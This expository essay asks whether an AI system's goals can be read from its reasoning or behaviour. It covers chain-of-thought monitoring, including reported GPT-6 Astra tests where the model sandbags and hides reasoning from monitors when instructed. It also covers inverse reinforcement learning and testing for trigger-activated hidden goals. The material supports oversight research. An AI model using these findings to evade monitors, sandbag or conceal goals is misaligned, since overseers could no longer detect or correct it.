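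The limits of the transformer, the usual design for a language model, give a reason to expect the text to be informative as well as visible. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models therefore have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. It recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

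Early results supported this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor checked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was weaker than the model it checked.

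But the text need not reveal what drives the choice. The theorem guarantees only that an observer who reads "I chose B because it is cheaper" knows that these words are in the window, not that the price affected the choice. The network produces the explanation the same way it produces the answer, and training can affect either. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that scored the work were accidentally shown the reasoning too, and notes that Anthropic has had similar accidents. Scoring with the reasoning visible could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that monitorability had not declined.

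*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test to measure how informative the reasoning is. In the first, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to say which steps the model took to solve a problem that has only a few valid solutions. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats. These tests are closer to the question about goals than Liu and colleagues' theorem is, because they compare the reasoning with what influenced the model or what it did.

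### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is gradually declining (*An Alien Mind*).

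OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models' reasoning was of similar length, much of the gap closed, but not in every test. In one test involving health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning doesn't always reveal more than the final answer.

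Other tests measured how well models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told that they were being monitored. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it answered correctly.

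Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

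OpenAI also tested what happens when a model has reason to hide something. When researchers told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of them when the model was Sol. In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, and the monitor caught every successful attack. When they added only that its reasoning was being monitored, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

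Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But a monitor is supposed to provide evidence about a model's inclinations, and it can't do this reliably for behaviour the model can leave out of its reasoning.

There still seems to be a limit to what Astra can hide. The researchers asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems, each of which took it at least 1,000 tokens, while working on a programming task. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. So a goal that requires long planning would probably leave traces in the text, while one that requires only occasional wrong answers might not.

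### Reasoning between the words

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before producing a token. This raised worries that Astra reasons in vectors that nobody can read. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of the report, explains that such a model loops within each token and passes no extra hidden state from one token to the next. A looped transformer therefore isn't the type of model that Liu and colleagues proved could be unobservable. Their positive theorem still applies, since it allows the network to be any function, including one that loops a thousand times.

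The theorem guarantees little about how much of a model's reasoning appears in its tokens. Adding loops leaves the state just as observable, but it could let a model do more of its reasoning between tokens, so that the tokens explain less. Adding ordinary layers could do the same. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model bigger could equally let it rely less on written reasoning.

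A model's depth, meaning the number of calculations it can do in sequence before it has to write a token, matters more. Pachocki stated that all of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The analysis quotes Ryan Greenblatt's reply that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI has kept low for now and could easily raise. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that a limit on depth offers much protection unless it is very low. In the system card, OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This lends some support to Irving's doubt, because it suggests that monitoring can deteriorate without a large increase in depth.

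Some language models do carry a hidden vector from one token to the next. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, study one such family, called Mamba. Its hidden state h follows an equation much like Kalman's:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

Here x is the incoming token, and in Mamba the matrices themselves depend on the input. The text alone is no longer the state, and someone who joins halfway through a conversation may not be able to recover h from what the model writes afterwards. But a developer who has the weights, the starting value of h and all of the text can calculate h exactly by running a copy of the model. The same is true of a model that feeds vectors back to itself, as long as the developer also records any random choices. Reasoning in vectors may therefore be unobservable to an outsider who reads only the text, and a developer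 who can recover every number may still be unable to read them as reasoning.

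## Can a reward function be recovered from an agent's choices?

Even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation usually can't work out its reward function exactly. How close they can get depends on what they know about the agent's planning. If they know it always picks the best action for its goal, they can narrow down the reward function considerably, especially if they also choose the situations it faces. If they know nothing about how well it plans, its choices don't rule out any reward function.

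These results come from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied the reverse problem, partly to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Much of the later work tries to infer what people want, but the same mathematics applies when the agent is a machine.

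### Many rewards fit the same choices

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the first reward plus γ times the second, γ² times the third, and so on. The states describe the agent's surroundings, which the observer can see, so only R is hidden.

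Suppose a robot starts in a corridor. It can go home, which earns a reward of 3, or enter a workshop, which earns 0. In the workshop, it can repair a machine, which earns 8, or walk out, which earns 2. Going home, repairing the machine and walking out each end the task. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, entering the workshop and repairing the machine is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is more than the 3 from going home.

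An observer who sees the robot do this, and knows that it plans perfectly, learns two things about its rewards:

enter + 0.5 × repair ≥ home

repair ≥ walk out

Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities fit what the robot does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem that the same holds in general. If R lists the reward for each state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

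(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under the action, and I is the identity matrix. Each line of this condition requires that following the policy is worth at least as much as taking action a once and following the policy afterwards.

Setting R to zero always satisfies the condition. An agent that receives the same reward at every step, whatever it does, has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal for it, including the observed one. Ng and Russell call the existence of so many fitting rewards "degeneracy". They suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb, and the agent's actual reward might be one of the others.

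### Potential shaping

Some of these alternatives follow a simple formula. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of zero wherever the task ends. Then replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as potential shaping. For the robot, suppose the potential is 10 in the workshop and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
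|---|---|---|
| Go home | 3 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |
| Enter the workshop | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 |
| Repair the machine | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |
| Walk out | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |

Under the shaped reward, entering and repairing is worth 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, and going home is still worth 3. In the workshop, repairing is still worth 6 more than walking out. The robot therefore makes the same choices, but someone who read only the last column might think it enjoys visiting workshops and dislikes repairing machines.

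The robot's choices stay the same because the added terms cancel. It gains 0.5 × 10 when it enters the workshop and loses 10 one step later, which is also discounted to 0.5 × 10. In general, shaping changes the return of every route from a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it can't change which route is best. This holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

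### What each kind of data leaves open

An observer might have more data than a list of the agent's best actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which rewards remain possible given several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it. They call the reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of possible rewards but not to a single one.

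One kind of data comes from an agent that makes mistakes in a regular way. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value assumes that it acts optimally afterwards and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. With β = 1, the robot would enter the workshop about 73% of the time, because doing so is worth 1 more than going home. An observer who knows β can work backwards from these frequencies:

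enter + 0.5 × repair − home = 1

repair − walk out = 6

The observer now has equations instead of inequalities, but only two for four unknown rewards. This determines the rewards up to potential shaping, which here means choosing one potential for the corridor and another for the workshop. If β is also unknown, the observer can't tell a careless agent with large rewards from a careful agent with small ones, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same frequencies. A similar problem arose after the first move of the tracker with unknown k.

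Another common method is to show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The table gives some of Skalse and colleagues' results for a fixed environment.

| What the observer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any reward with the same optimal actions |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
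| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

The last row is favourable because the comparisons can isolate a single step. For example, if a person compares entering the workshop with doing nothing, their answers distinguish a reward of 0 from a reward of 5.

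Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. A person who judges with β = 1 will prefer an outcome worth 4 to one worth 3 about 73% of the time, and an outcome worth 6 to one worth 3 about 95% of the time. A person who never made mistakes would choose the better outcome every time in both cases, so the observer would learn only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the mistakes following exactly the assumed pattern.

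### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They found that most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. For example, someone building a second robot for the same corridor can use either R or R′, because the optimal behaviour under both is to enter the workshop and repair the machine.

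If an agent always picks the better of two outcomes, its choices reveal how it ranks the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. Suppose an observer knows only that the agent prefers C to B and B to A. The values of A, B and C could be 1, 3 and 4, or they could be 1, 3 and 10. In the first case, an even gamble between A and C is worth 2.5, so the agent should take B. In the second, the gamble is worth 5.5, so the agent should take the gamble.

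Potential shaping seems a fairly mild ambiguity for someone who wants to know an AI system's goal, since it mostly affects when the reward arrives. The ambiguity about how an action's reward is divided among its possible results is more worrying, because reward functions that differ only in this division can make different actions optimal if the environment changes.

Suppose the robot can either pull a lever that releases a red or green box with equal probability, or take a guaranteed reward of 3. It pulls the lever. Each box might be worth 4 to it, or a red box might be worth 10 and a green one −2. The average is 4 in both cases, so the robot would make the same choices, and with the same frequencies if it were Boltzmann-rational. Now suppose it is moved to a building where the lever always releases a green box. It should keep pulling the lever if a green box is worth 4, but stop if a green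 box is worth −2.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the probabilities of an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one. Then, for any number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from the values of the agent's actions, including its policy. It assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depended only on the current state and action, this particular ambiguity would disappear, but an observer would need a reason to assume that.

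### Choosing the environments

An observer can correct a wrong inference by watching the agent in an environment that exposes the error. An observer who watched the robot in the second building would learn how much it values green boxes. Amin and Singh show how much an observer can learn this way if they choose the environments and the agent acts optimally in each one.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a reward might be unidentifiable. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment they consider. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this kind as superficial. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards would lead to different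 choices in some environment that the observer hasn't tried. More experiments can solve this problem.

Their method assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent a choice, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. The agent's choice reveals which of the two it values more. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates, so a knockout tournament finds the best state. A second tournament finds the worst.
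2. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Changing the odds of the gamble gradually reveals the state's value.

For example, suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best 10 and a third state 3. The agent prefers a 50% chance of the best state to the third state, because the gamble is worth 5. It turns down a 25% chance, which is worth 2.5, and accepts a 37.5% chance, which is worth 3.75. After these three tests, the observer knows that the third state's value lies between 25% and 37.5% of the way from worst to best, and each further test halves the range.

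Because the experimenter can test all the states in parallel, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of one part in 1,000, about 30 environments would be enough. The only reward the method can't rule out is a constant one, since an agent that doesn't care what happens could make any choices.

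Few experimenters can redesign an environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. If an agent crosses another square on its way to the most valuable one, a single maze can't show whether it values that square too. Different walls can force it to choose between the two. Even the best single-maze method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average. An algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible did better.

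Changing the agent's discount rate can have a similar effect. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, entering the workshop and repairing the machine is worth 1.6 under the original reward R, so the robot goes home for 3. Under the shaped reward R′ it is worth 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, so the robot still enters the workshop. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for a class of agents that randomise their choices, observing the agent under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Observers of an AI system may not be able to change its discount rate, if it has anything that corresponds to one, but they can usually change its environment.

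All these methods require the agent to pursue the same reward in every experiment and to choose as it would outside the experiment. A system that can recognise tests may choose differently during them. The methods also require the observer to know how the agent turns its reward into choices.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Suppose the robot's true discount rate is 0.2, so it goes home, but the observer believes the rate is 0.5. If the observer knows that going home is worth 3 and entering the workshop is worth 0, they will conclude that the repair is worth at most 6, since otherwise the robot would have stayed to do it. The repair is actually worth 8. More observations of the same choice would only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

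Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong a model of behaviour can be before it gives a wrong reward. They argue that this question matters in practice because nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of how human preferences lead to human behaviour. For each of the standard models, they derive exact conditions on how far the agent's real policy can depart from the model before the inference fails. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

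Even a correct model of how an agent chooses is sometimes not enough to recover its reward function. Most work assumes that agents discount exponentially, so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a constant γ. Psychologists often find that a hyperbolic rule fits people's choices better, with a reward t steps away counting for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before buying, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

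If the person follows each preference as it arises, they pay for a membership and never use it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and perfect planning would have to conclude that the person didn't mind paying. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents whose discounting isn't exponential, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even if the observer knows the discounting rule. This result is mainly about people, but an AI system trained on human writing or choices might also have preferences that shift with time, and the standard method wouldn't guarantee that an observer noticed.

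### When the agent's rationality is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both an agent's reward and how the agent acts on it. The paper describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

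For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. This is true because one planner, p, produces π whatever reward it receives. Here are four pairs of planner and reward that each explain why the robot enters the workshop and repairs the machine, along with what the robot would do in each case if someone replaced its planner with a perfect one.

| Reward | Planner | With a perfect planner instead |
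|---|---|---|
| R, the original reward | Picks the best policy | Enters and repairs |
| −R, its opposite | Picks the worst policy | Enters and walks out |
| Zero for everything | Always enters and repairs, whatever the reward | Could do anything |
| 1 for whatever the robot now does, 0 for anything else | Takes the largest immediate reward | Enters and repairs |

A robot that wants to avoid making repairs but always chooses the worst actions for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants to make repairs and chooses the best actions. Even an observer who knows what the robot would do in every state can't tell from its behaviour which goal it has, so observing it in more environments doesn't help.

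The last column of the table shows why the difference could still matter. As long as the planner stays the same, all four descriptions give the same predictions, so any of them will do for predicting the robot. But developers regularly try to make AI systems better at planning, and the four robots could behave differently after such a change. Someone who tried to help the robot get what it wants would also need the right pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy such a helper follows, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and reward.

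### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Three of the four explanations look contrived, so it's natural to prefer the simplest one, as scientists often do when several theories fit their data. In their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair in the table's third row is nearly that simple, because its reward is zero and its planner, which ignores the reward, needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy. The same is true of the pair in the fourth row. Turning a planner and reward into their opposites, as in the second row, takes only two minus signs, so a sensible explanation and its reverse are always about equally simple.

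An observer can't identify a program's goal by measuring the length of its code. For example, the shortest description of a chess program's moves probably includes an instruction to search for a win. An observer could take that instruction as evidence of a goal, but the contrived explanation can put the entire instruction in the planner and leave the reward at zero.

The argument depends on a programming language in which these operations are short. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible planner-reward pair could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find the same problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the zero reward,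 but usually not the reversed pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

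This conjecture is less convincing for AI systems. If a small program really does consist of a search procedure and a scoring rule, the sensible explanation of its behaviour may be as short as any other. Simplicity would then not favour a wrong explanation, but the observer still couldn't use it to identify the right one.

### Assumptions that narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, since people do it every day and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. The paper calls these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely.

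Even a weak assumption can rule out some reward functions. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent gets more of its own reward than it would by choosing at random. Under R, the robot gets 4 and random choices would average 2.75, so R remains possible. Under −R, it gets −4 and random choices would average −2.75, so the observer can reject −R, along with the zero reward. The reward function that rewards the robot for whatever it does also remains possible, and ruling it out would take another assumption, for instance about what kinds of things the agent could value.

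Stronger assumptions give more precise answers. If we assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the positive results described earlier hold again, but the assumption may be wrong. A compromise is to start with a planner of roughly that kind and let a learning algorithm adjust it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this promising, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

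It is unclear which assumptions are safe to make about an AI system. People's sense of what counts as a mistake comes mostly from dealing with other people, whose abilities and interests resemble their own. If a language model gives a wrong answer to an easy question, an observer may not know whether it failed to work out the answer or had some reason not to give it. Calling the answer a mistake assumes that the model was trying to answer correctly.

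The agent's algorithm is another source of information. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

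If Alice ran on a program, its code might show how she decided to call, which the call itself didn't reveal. One version of the program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it's above 50%, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's below 50%. However, reading the code only works if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A trained neural network's variables have no labels, so the reader needs other evidence of what they represent.

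### Training a policy to be observable

Developers can also train agents whose behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) did this with a simulated aircraft that has to stay close to a point on the ground. An observer sees only the aircraft's steering commands, which set how steeply it banks, and tries to work out its position and velocity relative to the point.

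An aircraft trained only on the task tends to fly to the point and circle it. Circling makes the aircraft hard to locate, because its bank angle is constant throughout the circle and an aircraft in a different position would give the same readings. Its commands are more informative while it is flying to the point. The tracker at rest on its target had a similar problem.

The researchers then trained a second policy with an additional reward. At each step, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems estimated the aircraft's position and velocity from its commands, and this reward was higher when the estimate was close to the true values. They tested each policy on 14,500 simulated flights of 200 seconds.

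| Result | Trained on the task only | Also trained to be observable |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a final position error under 10 m | About 60% | About 90% |
| Mean final position error | 274.3 m | 12.15 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

Much of the difference in the mean comes from the 32% of flights in which the estimator completely lost track of the aircraft trained only on the task. Without those flights, the mean error for that aircraft falls to 21.77 m, still well above that of the observable policy. The observable policy performed about 1% worse on the task. It also flew in rough circles, but placed them slightly to one side of the target.

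An observability matrix like the one in the rank test helps to explain the improvement. Neither policy revealed the full state at any single moment. But the readings from the observable policy over about 50 seconds, or two circuits, were enough to determine it, because different moments revealed different parts.

The observer in Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's paper is given the aircraft's policy, its goal and a model of how it moves, and recovers only its position. One could try to extend the method to goals by treating the target as part of the state, as with the tracker. An agent would then earn extra reward for acting in ways that let an estimator identify its target. This could work for an agent that receives its target as an explicit input, because the trainers would know the right answer. It is harder to see how it would work for a goal that a model acquired in training. The aircraft's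 simulator could compare every guess with the true position, but a language model's trainers know only what goal they intended it to have. If they rewarded the model whenever the estimator's output was that goal, they might be training it to look as if it had the goal, whether or not it did.

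## How much testing does it take to expose a goal that acts only under some conditions?

One test can be enough if the testers know which condition triggers the goal. If they don't, they may need millions, even for a simple machine. When tests reveal no such goal, trust in that result should therefore depend more on what the testers can safely assume about the condition than on how many tests they ran.

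### A tracker with a switch

Suppose the tracker has a switch, which the observer sets with the input u. While u is 0, the tracker moves halfway to zero at each step, as its makers intended. While u is 1, it moves halfway to a hidden target g:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 u(t) g

When u is 0, a tracker that starts at 4 gives the readings 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, whatever its target is, so a million more such readings would not help identify the target. But if the observer sets u to 1 after the second reading, a tracker with a target of 8 moves from 2 to 5, while one with a target of −8 moves to −3. The input u = 1 is a trigger, an input or circumstance under which a system departs from its usual pattern of behaviour.

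The rank test gives 1 when the switch u is at 0, as it did when we cut the tracker's link to its target, and 2 when u is at 1, as it did for the original tracker. So some input can bring out this target, unlike the harmless kind.

When the observer knows a linear system's matrices, the choice of inputs makes no difference because, as Hermann and Krener point out, if any input distinguishes two starting states, every input does. This isn't true of nonlinear systems in general. In the switched tracker, the input multiplies the target, so one step after the observer sets u, trackers with targets of 8 and −8 differ by 8u, which is zero when u is 0.

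Hermann and Krener call a nonlinear system observable if, for every pair of states, some permitted input produces different outputs. The switched tracker meets this definition, although an observer who never touches the switch learns nothing about its target. So proving that a system is observable doesn't show that any particular set of tests would reveal its state. Hermann and Krener add that an observer may have to move the system far from where it started, or wait a long time, to tell two states apart. For example, if the hidden target acted only at positions above 100, small pushes near zero would never reveal it.

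### Moving in order to learn

Animals and robots often move in ways that make their surroundings easier to perceive, which biologists and engineers call active sensing. In *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation*, Cellini, Boyacıoğlu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated quadcopter flying in a steady wind. Its sensors measured only the direction it was facing, the direction it was travelling and the direction of the air flowing past it. The quadcopter couldn't determine the wind direction while flying straight, but it could while turning. Flying straight repeats the same three angles, which fit many combinations of wind and speed. A turn changes the angles while the wind stays the same, so fewer combinations fit.

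The manoeuvre was unnecessary when the researchers added direct measurements of ground speed and airspeed, which made the wind direction observable even in straight flight. With different sensors, which measured acceleration and the apparent movement of the ground below, none of the manoeuvres they tried revealed the wind direction, although speeding up or slowing down revealed the quadcopter's altitude. The right manoeuvre therefore depends on both the sensors and what the observer wants to know.

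Cellini and colleagues find useful manoeuvres by simulating a quadcopter's flight, changing one hidden quantity slightly and calculating how much the sensor readings change. Doing the same for an AI system's hidden goal requires a model of how the goal would affect behaviour. A quadcopter's designers know how wind acts on the aircraft, but testers of a language model often lack such a model and have to guess which situation would reveal the goal.

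### What Moore's experiments can and can't determine

The tracker's switch has only two positions, but a trigger can also be a sequence of inputs. The usual model for this is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and responds to each input by producing an output and moving to a new state. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about such a machine by supplying inputs and watching outputs. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis credit him with the basic framework for such testing problems.

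*Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts one of Moore's theorems, about an experimenter who knows a machine's design but not its starting state. Moore proved that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. The text compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which concerns an electron's position and velocity.

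A machine with two buttons and three states, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. The left button lights a lamp only if the machine is in C, and the right button lights it only if the machine is in A. Pressing either button leaves the machine in A. One press is enough to distinguish any two states, using the right button for A and B, the left for B and C, and either for A and C. But if the machine starts in B, the lamp stays dark on the first press, which is consistent with two starting states. A second press can't distinguish them, because the machine is now in A wherever it started.

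This problem is easier to avoid with software. A developer can start two copies in the same state and press the left button on one and the right button on the other. If both lamps are dark, the developer can conclude that both copies started in B. An outsider talking to a single AI agent that remembers previous conversations can't do this, because each question may change how the agent answers the next one.

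Even with unlimited copies of a machine, an experimenter who doesn't know its design faces a second limit. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a machine would pass every test in a finite set if it behaved correctly for the first N inputs, where N is the length of the longest test, and differently after that. So no finite set of tests can show that a machine is correct unless the testers assume something about what might be wrong with it.

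### The combination lock

Moore also introduced the combination lock as an example of a machine that is hard to test. Suppose the tracker's switch closes only when someone enters a six-digit code, and a wrong digit resets the lock. There are a million possible codes, so someone who tries them in random order, without repeats, will need about 500,000 attempts on average and has a 1% chance of succeeding within 10,000.

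The lock needs only seven states, because it only has to track how many correct digits it has received, from none to six. A seventh digit would add one state and multiply the number of codes by ten. A small machine can therefore require an enormous number of tests. A language model accepts many more possible inputs than a keypad. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion sequences of three tokens.

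A tester who enters a wrong code learns almost nothing, because the attempt rules out only that code. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the tester could find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 attempts. Lee and Yannakakis describe a more powerful aid, a "status message" that makes a machine report its current state. They note that some real communication systems allow something similar, because testers can read the variables that represent the state.

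### Conformance testing

Engineers use conformance testing to check whether a machine that runs a communication protocol behaves as its specification requires. The specification gives the correct output and next state for every input in every state. The tester can't look inside the machine, but assumes that it doesn't change during testing and has at most a certain number of states.

Consider a turnstile, which is also one of Vaandrager and Melse's examples. This one unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after one person has pushed through. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. If the tester can reliably return it to the locked state before each test, three short tests are enough:

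- Push twice. The bar should be locked both times.
- Insert a coin and push twice. The bar should move the first time and be locked the second.
- Insert two coins and push. The bar should move.

If a turnstile has at most two states and passes all three tests, it behaves correctly for every sequence of coins and pushes, however long. The tests work because pushing the bar shows which state the turnstile is in. They check both states and all four combinations of state and input.

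A specification with n states and p possible inputs has pn combinations of state and input to check. For each combination, the tester may need up to n − 1 input sequences to confirm which state the machine ended up in, and each test may take on the order of n steps. Lee and Yannakakis therefore give a total test length proportional to pn³ for a machine with a reliable reset and no extra states. They cite Vasilevskii's proof that some machines require tests of this length.

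A faulty machine might have extra states that aren't in the specification. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a method that allows for up to k of them. The tester goes to each state in the specification, tries every possible sequence of k + 1 inputs, and checks which state the machine ends up in. This multiplies the total length of the tests by roughly p to the power k, where p is the number of possible inputs. The turnstile has two inputs, so the number of tests doubles with each extra state allowed for.

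| Extra states allowed | Tests needed by this method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 96 |
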